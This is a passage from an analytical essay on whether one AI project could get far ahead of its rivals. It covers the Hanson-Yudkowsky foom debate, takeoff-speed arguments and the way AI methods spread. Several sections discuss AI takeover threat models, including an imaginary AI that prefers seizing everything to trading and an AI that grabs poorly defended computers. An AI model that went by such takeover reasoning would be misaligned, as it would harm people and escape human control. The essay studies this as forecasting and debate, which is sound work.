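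The new copies of Photoshop have not yet weakened Adobe's market position much. GIMP, a free image editor, has existed since the 1990s, and Mint's *What is ArtCraft?* judges GIMP and several other free programs more mature than the new copies. Professionals also depend on Photoshop plug-ins, which ArtCraft does not support. But the copies' familiar menus remove one of the obstacles to switching that kept people away from GIMP, so the copies may win more users as they become reliable.

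Leading firms can still use the law to stop an obvious copy quickly. An OpenAI employee unveiled an AI-made imitation of the online game RuneScape on September 6, 2026. RuneScape's owner had sent a legal notice by September 9, and the employee closed the game, according to GamesRadar+'s *ChatGPT employee makes a "RuneScape clone," immediately gets slapped by Jagex lawyers*. Other developers are becoming more secretive. The Spanish studio Digital Sun postponed a public test of its next game because it feared someone would copy the game and sell it before the launch, according to VGC's *ReVamp developer cancels public playtest in case AI users reverse engineer it* (2026).

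Companies can also keep the important parts of a program on their own computers. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Intezer used AI agents to rebuild Slack, a workplace messaging program, well enough to add a feature. The researchers had the part that runs on a user's computer but could not download the part that runs on Slack's servers, so the agents had to write a substitute by studying the messages between the two parts and reading Slack's documentation. Walmart's in-house systems are even harder to copy, because the company does not give competitors any part of the software.

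## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Walmart gained an advantage by building software for its own use and not selling it. In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described an extreme version of that strategy on the blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, using each better tool to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

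Hanson was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thought that an AI might do something similar by redesigning itself. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The two argued in blog posts for weeks, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts with some later ones. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden rise, over weeks or even hours, to abilities far beyond everyone else's.

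Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and change the world enormously. Hanson expected the next great change in technology to make the world economy double in a week to a month, but he doubted that a single project would get most of that growth. He put the chance that one AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at less than 1 percent, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

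### Why Engelbart did not take over the world

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's research team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including the people designing better computer tools. His team built a working system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse shown in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing.

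Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson wrote that the team's tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving them. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. A useful tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

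Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart never had a chance, but he explained it with an idea from nuclear physics. A chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. For tools, the equivalent is how much further improvement each improvement brings about. Suppose a compiler makes programs 20 percent faster, and its makers run it on its own code. It then gets 20 percent more optimising done in the same time, so the next version is 24 percent faster than the original, the one after that 24.8 percent, and the gains stop at 25 percent. The multiplication factor is 0.2. When it is below 1, the total gain is

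first improvement / (1 − multiplication factor)

The gains keep growing if the factor is even slightly above 1. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the factor reached 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off. Yudkowsky argued that a gradual improvement in AI could similarly have a sudden effect.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's factor was far below 1. Engelbart may have expected word processing to make researchers 20 percent more productive, but if they spent only a tenth as much effort struggling with typewriters as he supposed, the real gain was 2 percent. Engelbart's team also got nearly all of its technology from outside. If a group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent.

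Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that a company dependent on everyone else's inventions could not outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky believed that an AI could escape this dependence by doing more and more of the research itself. The closest thing to a test was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb, some of which suggested new rules or modified old ones, and it became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But it ran out of useful changes to make to itself, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky blamed its lack of the abstract understanding that people have. The result is at least as good evidence that a program gains little from being able to modify itself if it doesn't know what to change.

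### What decides how far ahead the best competitor gets

Hanson also asked how much better the best product will be than the others when several firms are designing an ordinary product, such as the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed the factors that matter, and added several that Yudkowsky suggested.

| Factor | Effect on the best competitor's lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Wider | Firms with more to spend can do better work |
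| Cumulative advantage | Wider | Winning once makes it easier to win again |
| Resources that are cheap to grab and defend | Wider | The first firm to take them gains a further advantage |
| Longer or costlier development | Wider | Results have more room to differ |
| Lumpy design | Wider | Quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones |
| Legal barriers | Wider | Firms cannot share standards, information or inputs |
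| Information leaks | Narrower | Rivals copy the best design |
| Shared standards | Narrower | Rivals can understand and use what leaks |
| Interdependence | Narrower | The winner's suppliers gain too |
| Antitrust policy | Narrower | Society limits how much a few firms can win |
| More competitors | Narrower over the second best, wider over the average | The top places fill up, but the best of many is further from the middle |
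| Firms owning shares in each other | Either | They share more information but mind less if one of them wins |
| Many separate niches | More firms survive | Each firm can adapt to different customers |
| Demand that is sensitive to quality | Wider in sales | A small difference in quality decides who buys |
| Network effects | Wider in sales, though not necessarily in quality | Users want what other users have |

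Adding competitors narrows the leader's average lead over its closest rival but widens its lead over the typical firm. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. With two firms, the better one beats its rival by about 11 points on average and the typical firm by about 6. With ten firms, the best beats the second best by only about 5 points but the typical firm by about 15.

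Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and proposed others. He put most emphasis on recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He also thought that leads would be larger where competitors' designs differed greatly, since that makes a rival's methods harder to use. He expected smaller leads where competitors had similar values, because they would share information more willingly, or where they could make binding agreements to divide the gains. A successful competitor might also split into several that later diverged. Some resources are exclusive, so an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out.

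Hanson did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. The list does not settle that disagreement because it gives no weights. An AI developer might have large cumulative advantages and also leak a lot of information. Someone would have to measure both effects to know which was stronger.

### Farming, industry and the human brain

Hanson argued that leaders had become less dominant over the long run. The form of life that everything alive today descends from left no trace of any others, and early humans also displaced their competitors. But farming and then industry spread with much less inequality between early and late adopters. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards.

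Comparing species with people clarifies his reasoning. Species boundaries block most transfers of useful genes, so when human ancestors developed better brains, chimpanzees could not copy them. The improvement could spread only as humans spread. People, however, can learn from other people, as American manufacturers did when Samuel Slater rebuilt British spinning machinery from memory.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of events that differed in many ways besides how much information leaked. It also concerns how a technology spreads over time, and when growth is fast, a short delay can mean a large gap in capability. If the economy doubled every month, as in the slower version of Hanson's forecast, a country one month behind would have half the leader's output, or about a twentieth if the economy doubled every week.

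Yudkowsky thought the human brain was a better precedent for AI than farming or industry. He argued that an AI would gain most from changes to how it thinks, and that people could not adopt those changes any more than a chimpanzee could adopt a human cortex. Hanson replied that other AIs could adopt them. He asked why, if several AIs existed, one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the rest, as inventions spread among people.

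### Whether AIs could copy each other

Yudkowsky answered that AI designs had too little in common. In 2008 researchers were working on many incompatible approaches and could not buy a standard body of learned knowledge to plug into a new system. He expected an AI to find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to an AI built differently. Even two AIs of the same design might not understand each other. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further ideas on it, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages.

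Hanson thought the variety of AI designs in 2008 was typical of a young field and would shrink. New technologies often start out in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for the post, before most producers settle on whatever works best. Once they share a design, an improvement to one product is easy to use in another.

Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs did trade improvements, as Hanson expected, they might stay level with each other while leaving people behind. Copying would then keep any single AI from dominating the others, but it would not help humans, who would lack the absorptive capacity to take part.

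### Knowledge or design

How far an AI could get ahead also depends on what makes it capable. If it needs a vast amount of knowledge that many people have built up, one project will struggle to produce that knowledge alone, and rivals can draw on it too. If it mainly needs a better design, a single discovery could put one project far ahead.

After his work on EURISKO, Lenat concluded that design was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. He started Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense facts by hand in a form a computer can reason with. Hanson found Lenat's view plausible. He thought Cyc had collected a spectacularly large body of knowledge, and that serious AI projects would want to import it if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed.

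Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string of characters and checking what the system could still do. A chess computer would play just as well, because its skill does not depend on the names of the pieces. Cyc, in his view, could still count and check some simple logic, but its statements about the world were labels that only a human reader understood. Hanson objected that people would fail this test too, since anyone who had to speak in random strings could not hold a conversation.

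Hanson later extended the argument to cities. *Is the City-ularity Near?*, his 2010 post in the collection, cites an estimate that land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006. He attributed this value to how people there have organised themselves, though nobody fully understands why the city works. In principle, someone with a deep theory of cities could design a far better one, become immensely rich and use the money to design another. Nobody worries about this, and Hanson's explanation applied to minds as well as cities: both work well by getting many details right, and the parts of each depend on each other too much for anyone to redesign the whole at once.

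Yudkowsky replied to this kind of argument with the example of calculus, where a single insight made a whole range of problems easy and gave people who had it a sudden advantage over those who didn't. He thought that insights about intelligence would give some AI projects the same kind of advantage over others, and that an AI would improve much faster once it could do AI research itself. Hanson accepted that such insights exist but suspected that most are narrow and a few are very broad. Neither of them could say how many broad ones remained. Calculus is also an awkward example of a lasting lead, because Newton and Leibniz discovered it within about a decade of each other and other mathematicians soon learned it from them.

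### Whether a leader could do without everyone else

Hanson had been arguing against self-sufficiency for years. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) noted that many visions of the future include something that needs unusually little from the rest of the world, such as a space colony or a tiny factory that can build anything. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to set up in Antarctica or under the sea than in space, but few people want to live in one, because the worldwide division of labour made people rich. He wrote that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, which are still far ahead.

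Hanson argued that a single group could take over everything only under two conditions. Progress in its field would have to depend only on advances within that field, which a small team could keep producing, and that progress would have to be enough to dominate all other fields. Most technologies fail both conditions. An AI company, for example, buys chips from a manufacturer that relies on hundreds of other suppliers.

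Because of comparative advantage, even a leader far ahead of its followers can gain by trading with them rather than ignoring them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the leader could instead take what the followers have. He gave an imaginary AI a payoff of 10 for sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over everything, and expected it to choose the 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the payoff from taking over would be lower if the attack might fail. But Hanson's argument holds only if the leader cannot win by force or is unwilling to try.

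Hanson thought firms' willingness to share depended partly on what they expected. Firms that expect their competitors to seek ordinary profits will let themselves depend on each other. If they believe one side will win everything, they will hoard their discoveries and prepare for a fight, and the belief will come true. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen with some technologies, but thought the leader in AI might be able to take over even after rivals had made an honest effort to share.

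Yudkowsky also questioned whether specialisation would always pay. A typical computer has its own general-purpose processor and graphics chip and does not send hard problems to specialised machines elsewhere, even though sending data is extremely cheap. He admitted that this proved nothing. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing had both adapted to present conditions, and that nobody could be sure which way future conditions would change them.

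### A lead of fifty minutes

Yudkowsky argued that a lead becomes more dangerous as a competitor takes control of its own supply chain. A laboratory that made a battery 50 percent better in 2008 would still have needed years and a new factory to benefit much from it, and its competitors would have learned of the discovery in the meantime. A competitor with machines that could build anything from raw materials could use the same discovery at once.

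He added researchers who were brain emulations, which are computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to think as those people would. In his example, several countries have emulations running at 10,000 times human speed, and one country finds a way to make them think 50 percent faster. Its rivals get the same improvement 50 minutes later.

At 10,000 times human speed, 50 minutes is 500,000 minutes of thinking, or about 347 days. The rivals' researchers do almost a year of work before they catch up on the first discovery, while the leader's researchers do almost a year and a half. Yudkowsky supposed that the leader uses the extra half year to find two more 50 percent improvements. Its emulations then run at 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 10,000 = 33,750 times human speed, while its rivals have just reached 15,000. If the rivals keep copying everything with a delay of 50 minutes, the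 calendar lag stays the same, but the leader does more than three years of research in the next 50 minutes.

In another of his examples, a country gets working emulations a day before anyone else. They start at 10,000 times human speed, so the first hour gives them about a year, and by the end of it they have raised their speed to 100,000 times human speed. After another hour they reach a million. At that rate, they would do about 2,500 years of work in the remaining 22 hours of the lead.

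Yudkowsky used the two stories to show that races become less stable when competitors have their own suppliers and researchers in-house. He did not expect events to follow either one. The stories leave out anything that takes a fixed amount of time, such as an experiment on a physical material. The advantage also disappears if emulations arrive while computers are slow, because emulated researchers running at a hundredth of human speed would give their owner no sudden lead.

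Yudkowsky granted that a factory might become self-sufficient gradually, making 25 percent of its own parts, then 50, then 90, then 99, with rivals only slightly behind at every stage. He was willing to believe that no country would get a sudden advantage from molecular manufacturing, mainly because designing and engineering new products would still be difficult even once manufacturing them was easy. He expected AI progress to be more abrupt because it would depend more on insights and because existing computers might have a lot of unused capacity that a better program could exploit.

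Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, thought a leader could grow quickly even without its own supply chain. The first project with affordable emulations could rent more computers and run more researchers on them, so it would get much more research for each dollar than its rivals. Hanson answered that the leader could rent those researchers out instead, so it would give up that income by using them itself. James Miller, an economist who also contributed, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow what it needed. These replies show that the leader might be richer without being better at research, but they do not fully answer Shulman, because a rival with plenty of borrowed money still can't hire emulations if the leader refuses to rent them.

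### Yudkowsky's equation

Yudkowsky described self-improvement as folding a graph in on itself. A wheelbarrow pushed at a constant speed covers the same distance every minute, but if its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the distance grows exponentially. He thought human minds were already improving technology roughly exponentially, so growth would be steeper still if technology also improved those minds.

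His equation for this was

dy/dt = e^y

Here y can stand for computer speed on the logarithmic scale used in the catch-up equation, so the speed itself is e^y. If human engineers double that speed every 18 months, it grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 26 months. With 26 months as the unit of time, dy/dt = 1. If the engineers are instead emulations that run on the computers they design, they think e^y times as fast when the computers are e^y times as fast as at the start, so dy/dt = e^y.

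Starting from y = 0, the solution is

y = −ln(1 − t), so speed = 1/(1 − t)

The speed doubles after 13 months, again after another 6.5, and again after another 3.25. At t = 1, or 26 months, it is infinite. No real machine could reach infinite speed, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point, but by then the computers might be thousands of times faster.

Under the same equation, a project's lead in capability can grow even while its lead in time stays constant. Suppose two projects follow the equation independently, one always a month behind the other. The leader is twice as fast as the follower when it has a month to go before the infinite point, and about 31 times as fast when it has a day to go. Copying at a fixed rate would not prevent this, because the leader's growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed number.

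Hanson objected that the equation left out the standard factors in economists' models of growth. Faster engineers still need factories and materials, for example, and each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. The last of these is easy to add. If the difficulty of the next improvement rises as e^(a × y), the equation becomes

dy/dt = e^((1 − a) × y)

With a = 0.5, the speed still becomes infinite, but after 52 months instead of 26. With a = 1, faster thinking and harder problems cancel out, and the computers double every 18 months as before. If a is above 1, progress slows down. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to die out or to explode, because a balance between the two effects would be a coincidence.

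Yudkowsky gave one reason to think *a* is low. Natural selection worked on the ancestors of humans at a roughly constant rate, and it did not seem to need exponentially more time for each further gain in intelligence. This is a single case, and natural selection works very differently from engineering. Hanson preferred ideas that economists had already tested on many kinds of growth, whereas Yudkowsky thought growth produced by human brains was a poor guide to what would happen once something redesigned the brains. The equation helps show what they disagreed about, but it does not predict an explosion without a measurement of *a*.

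### How their predictions have turned out

The debate contained several predictions about how AI would develop before anything like foom. Some are now fairly easy to judge.

| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Who has done better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will brain emulation come before other human-level AI? | Probably | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
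| Will AI designs converge, so that improvements spread? | Yes | Not easily | Hanson, with exceptions |
| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Yes | A good design can do without much of it | Hanson, narrowly |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes, perhaps about ten | Unclear |

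Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc. Modern language models learned far more from ordinary text than Cyc's staff entered by hand, and their developers did not need to import Cyc's facts. In 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or possibly even 1996. But modern AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network much larger than its makers could have trained without graphics chips. For years afterwards, the computing power used for the largest AI systems doubled about every six months. Hanson had said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes much of what happened.

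Some readers think this judgement is too harsh on Yudkowsky. Algorithms have also improved quickly, and researchers in 2008 might have made rapid progress with today's methods on the computers they had. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. These points support his view that better algorithms could be found. But developers found them while using enormous amounts of computing power, and a basement project would have struggled to do the same.

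The prediction about shared designs matters most for whether copying holds leaders back. Hanson was right that the variety of designs in 2008 would not last. Most leading language models now use variants of one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. But Yudkowsky was partly right about the apple. Engineers can combine two neural networks by averaging their internal numbers if both started from the same partly trained network, but this generally fails if the two were trained separately. One model can learn from another's outputs, but nobody can simply copy a fact from one model's memory to another's. So developers have easily adopted each other's methods but have found it harder to transfer the knowledge inside a finished model.

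The evidence on whether AI needs to learn from human knowledge is more divided. In 2017 Google's DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games and surpassed every earlier player. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good design could quickly replace centuries of human learning. Hanson thought it was weak evidence, since he had always allowed that a narrow tool could improve quickly. Language models are much more general, and their developers started by training them on huge amounts of human writing. That favours Hanson, although it does not show that later systems will always need to start with human writing.

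It is hard to say who was right about insights because the two never agreed on how to count them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes, which sounds like Hanson's view, but the transformer is a fairly simple idea that has worked on many different problems, and that seems closer to Yudkowsky's.

Hanson's record on these questions is somewhat better, mainly because he was right about computing power and shared designs. That is some reason to trust his belief that leads in AI will stay limited, though not a strong one, because both men's predictions covered a period when human researchers did most of the AI research. Yudkowsky's argument for a runaway lead applies once an AI takes over that research.

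## How long a lead would have to be: arguments from 2014 to 2022

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. Later writers asked more narrowly whether a project only a few months ahead could do so before its rivals caught up. The answer depends on both the size of the lead and how long it takes to get far ahead.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technology and other strengths that would allow a project to take over the world, whether or not it tries. He thought one project might gain this advantage if its takeoff was quick enough. A takeoff is the period between the first AI of roughly human ability and AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years to decades.

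Bostrom argued that if a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together. A takeoff of several months could go either way, so it matters how far apart competitors usually are. Bostrom looked at past races between countries, including those for the atomic bomb and the satellite. Four of the best-known races had these lags:

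| Achievement | First country | Second country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Less than 1 month |

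Suppose a follower is six months behind, and a takeoff needs as much progress as AI developers make in five years at today's speed. At that speed, the follower is 90 percent of the way through when the leader finishes. If everyone works four times as fast, the takeoff lasts 15 months, and the follower is 60 percent of the way through when the leader finishes. At twenty times today's speed, it lasts three months, and the leader finishes three months before the follower begins.

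The result depends heavily on the assumed five years, and nobody knows the true figure. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* reports an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. If one project led another by six months, both would go through most of that period at the same time.

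Bostrom expected a fast or medium takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, explains that he expected progress to speed up after a "crossover" point, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion in the same series, pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. It should therefore be improving about as fast as the leader, so the leader would have to reach the crossover without much of a head start.

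Participants in the discussion also considered an estimate that a small project with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give it only a modest share of world output. It would produce about $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the 2014 total. Another participant objected that a project could steal from the rest of the world instead of outproducing it. Christiano thought a suddenly rich company was more likely to have its own assets seized.

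The history of the atomic bomb suggests that even a four-year lead may not be enough to take over the world. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it did not do so. Some participants thought it could have succeeded by destroying Soviet cities, but it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to the German invasion. The United States also had the world's largest economy, so a small company with the same lead would have had a much smaller chance.

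### A slightly worse AI, six months earlier

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, and more briefly in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, that a worse version of something is easier to build and that a slightly worse AI would have almost as big an effect. By the time anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, several rivals should therefore have AIs that are nearly as good. Companies and governments would already be using these for research and defence, so the leader would be trying to overpower a world much more capable than today's.

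Christiano expressed this view as a forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years means growing at about six times today's rate, and doubling in one year means about 25 times, so under his forecast the world would have some years of fast growth before the fastest growth began.

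Part of Christiano's argument concerns investment. If a company can raise $100 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier someone could have raised $50 billion to train an AI that would merely transform it, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. The same applies to someone spending $25 billion before that. Each opportunity attracts another investor, so the leader should have close followers.

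This requires that investors see the opportunity in time, that half the money buys an AI that is still extremely useful, and that its owner can put it to work within months. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a point-by-point discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky doubted that such useful forerunners would exist. He pointed out that nobody launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thought regulation would delay the profits, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

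Yudkowsky's main example was again human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains very similar to ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being good at science or technology, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every version useful. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's interpretation that a small change in design can sometimes produce a very large change in ability. Christiano considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule.

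In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a nearer-term prediction on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more, while Christiano put it below 4 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that abilities can arrive suddenly. But the two rivals did so at the same Olympiad, so the advance did not put one developer alone in the lead.

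In the six-month example, Christiano's argument is strongest at today's rate of progress. The follower's AI is only half a year's progress behind, and many customers would buy it at a lower price. If progress were four times as fast, the same six-month lag would equal two years of progress at today's rate, and if it were twenty times as fast, ten years. In the twenty-times case, the follower would have to cut its lag to nine days to stay as close in capability as it is today. The prospect of profit explains why there would be followers, but not why their lag would shrink that much.

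### The same lead in a faster world

Kokotajlo (2019) based an argument on this difficulty in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

He first claimed that, at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 times as fast, a three-year lead gives the same advantage as 30 years did then, and if it is 100 times as fast, a lead of less than four months does.

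By this measure, six months is not clearly enough at any of the three speeds. If today's speed is about that of the industrial era, a six-month lead at twenty times that speed equals ten years of industrial progress, and progress would have to be 60 times as fast for the lead to equal 30 years. Ten years was enough to make a fleet obsolete, but conquering the world would take far more than that. Kokotajlo wrote that a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years, although a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years.

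Kokotajlo thought a project could get years ahead by using everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, as many people assumed. He expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years to catch up.

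Christiano objected that a company that refuses to sell its technology earns less and so can afford fewer computers. Rich investors could support it, but not for long in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year, a fixed fund that could at first buy 10 percent of the world's computing power could buy only about 1 percent three years later. Kokotajlo replied that a government could keep up by taxing the growing economy. Another reader suggested that a company could sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. Leading AI developers have since done much the same by selling access to models that they keep on their own computers.

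Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed about whether followers could join forces. Kokotajlo thought a large coalition would struggle to keep secrets from the leader and would probably split into two or three rival groups. Christiano thought AI progress would depend more on computers, energy and data than on a few brilliant people, so a coalition could look much like the world economy, with members trading what they had. But he accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

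In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published in early 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument because he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the first stays three seconds ahead. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

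The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. The table shows the two extremes for a leader that is six months ahead today. In the middle column, the follower always reaches each point six months after the leader. In the last column, all of the speed-up comes from public discoveries, and the leader's secret ideas keep it ahead by six months of progress at today's speed.

| Speed of progress | Lead in capability if the lag stays at six months | Lag if the lead in capability stays the same |
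|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 6 months of today's progress | 6 months |
| 4 times | 2 years of today's progress | About 6 weeks |
| 20 times | 10 years of today's progress | 9 days |

Kokotajlo's original argument depends on conditions close to those in the middle column. He came to think that what the last column describes works strongly against any leader that produces only a small part of the world's progress. But he still believed that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30 percent figure.

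A reader asked whether the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. If so, the leader in the last column gets neither weaker nor stronger as its lag shrinks to nine days, and a faster pace of change alone would not turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one.

### Whether advances come in large lumps

A leader might also get ahead in a single jump. Hanson returned to this possibility in 2019, using citations as a rough measure of a research paper's importance. In every field, a few papers get far more citations than the rest, and researchers had found that the distribution looks much the same across fields once they adjusted for some fields citing more than others. Hanson saw no sign that progress in AI was unusually concentrated in a few large advances, so he expected no unusually large leads.

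Citations are a poor measure of the leads that matter most here. Researchers can only cite work they can read, so citation data leave out any discovery that a company keeps secret. A field with average lumpiness can also still produce an occasional enormous advance, as physics did with the atomic bomb.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, looked for such jumps. By 2020 it had found ten events that clearly advanced some measure of technology by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931 and the first nuclear weapons. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. Because the researchers looked for likely cases, these counts can't be used to estimate the odds that a new technology will jump. The examples do show that very large jumps are possible, though they seem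 to be uncommon.

A large jump does not guarantee a long lead. Nuclear weapons increased explosive power per unit of weight by an amount that would have taken thousands of years at the earlier rate of progress, but the Soviet Union had them 49 months after the United States.

A discovery of a given size extends a lead by less time when everyone is progressing faster. Suppose the leader in the six-month example makes a secret discovery equal to two years of progress at today's speed. If the follower has to make up the difference through its own research, the discovery adds two years to its lag at today's speed, six months at four times that speed and about five weeks at twenty times.

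The result is very different if the discovery speeds up only the leader's research. If the leader starts working twenty times as fast, it will make as much progress in six months as a follower still working at today's speed would make in ten years. Few of the ten jumps that AI Impacts found could have sped up research in this way. A longer bridge, for example, does not help engineers design the next one.

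## How AI methods spread between developers, 2017 to 2026

Since 2022 the leading AI developers have moved some way towards the secretive strategy that Kokotajlo described. Their rivals have still reproduced most of their big advances within about a year, but have found it much harder to match the leaders' chips and money.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. To build one, a developer needs five main things:

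| Input | Where a follower can get it | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Papers, released models, new employees, trial and error | Usually within months |
| Data | The internet, contractors, other models' outputs | Easily for ordinary text, less so for specialised training tasks |
| Skilled staff | Universities and rival developers | At a high price |
| Chips | Chip makers, or companies that rent out computing power | Only with a lot of money and, in some countries, a US licence |
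| Money | Investors, customers or a parent company | With difficulty, if the follower earns little |

Computing was the biggest expense early on. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, and eight similar models. It estimates that the average project of this kind spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Collecting GPT-3's raw text cost less than either.

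### Published papers

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer design, which is now standard. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year, so research that Google had paid for helped a future rival get started.

Developers still normally published their methods in the early 2020s. In every case Rethink Priorities studied, the developers published their model's design and training settings. EleutherAI, an independent research group, saved about a month by using OpenAI's settings instead of searching for its own, but it lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code.

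DeepMind and Google's other AI teams needed much less help. They already had the engineers, data and chips, and they learned from OpenAI that a very large language model was worth building. DeepMind had a better one, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had kept quiet, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, though it could have taken between one and 18 months.

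Meta published OPT-175B, its reproduction of GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3 came out. Meta spent about $6 million on computing, including preliminary experiments, while OpenAI had spent $49 million. Meta's cost was about an eighth of OpenAI's, far below the 65 percent that Mansfield found for manufactured products, but newer chips probably account for much of the saving.

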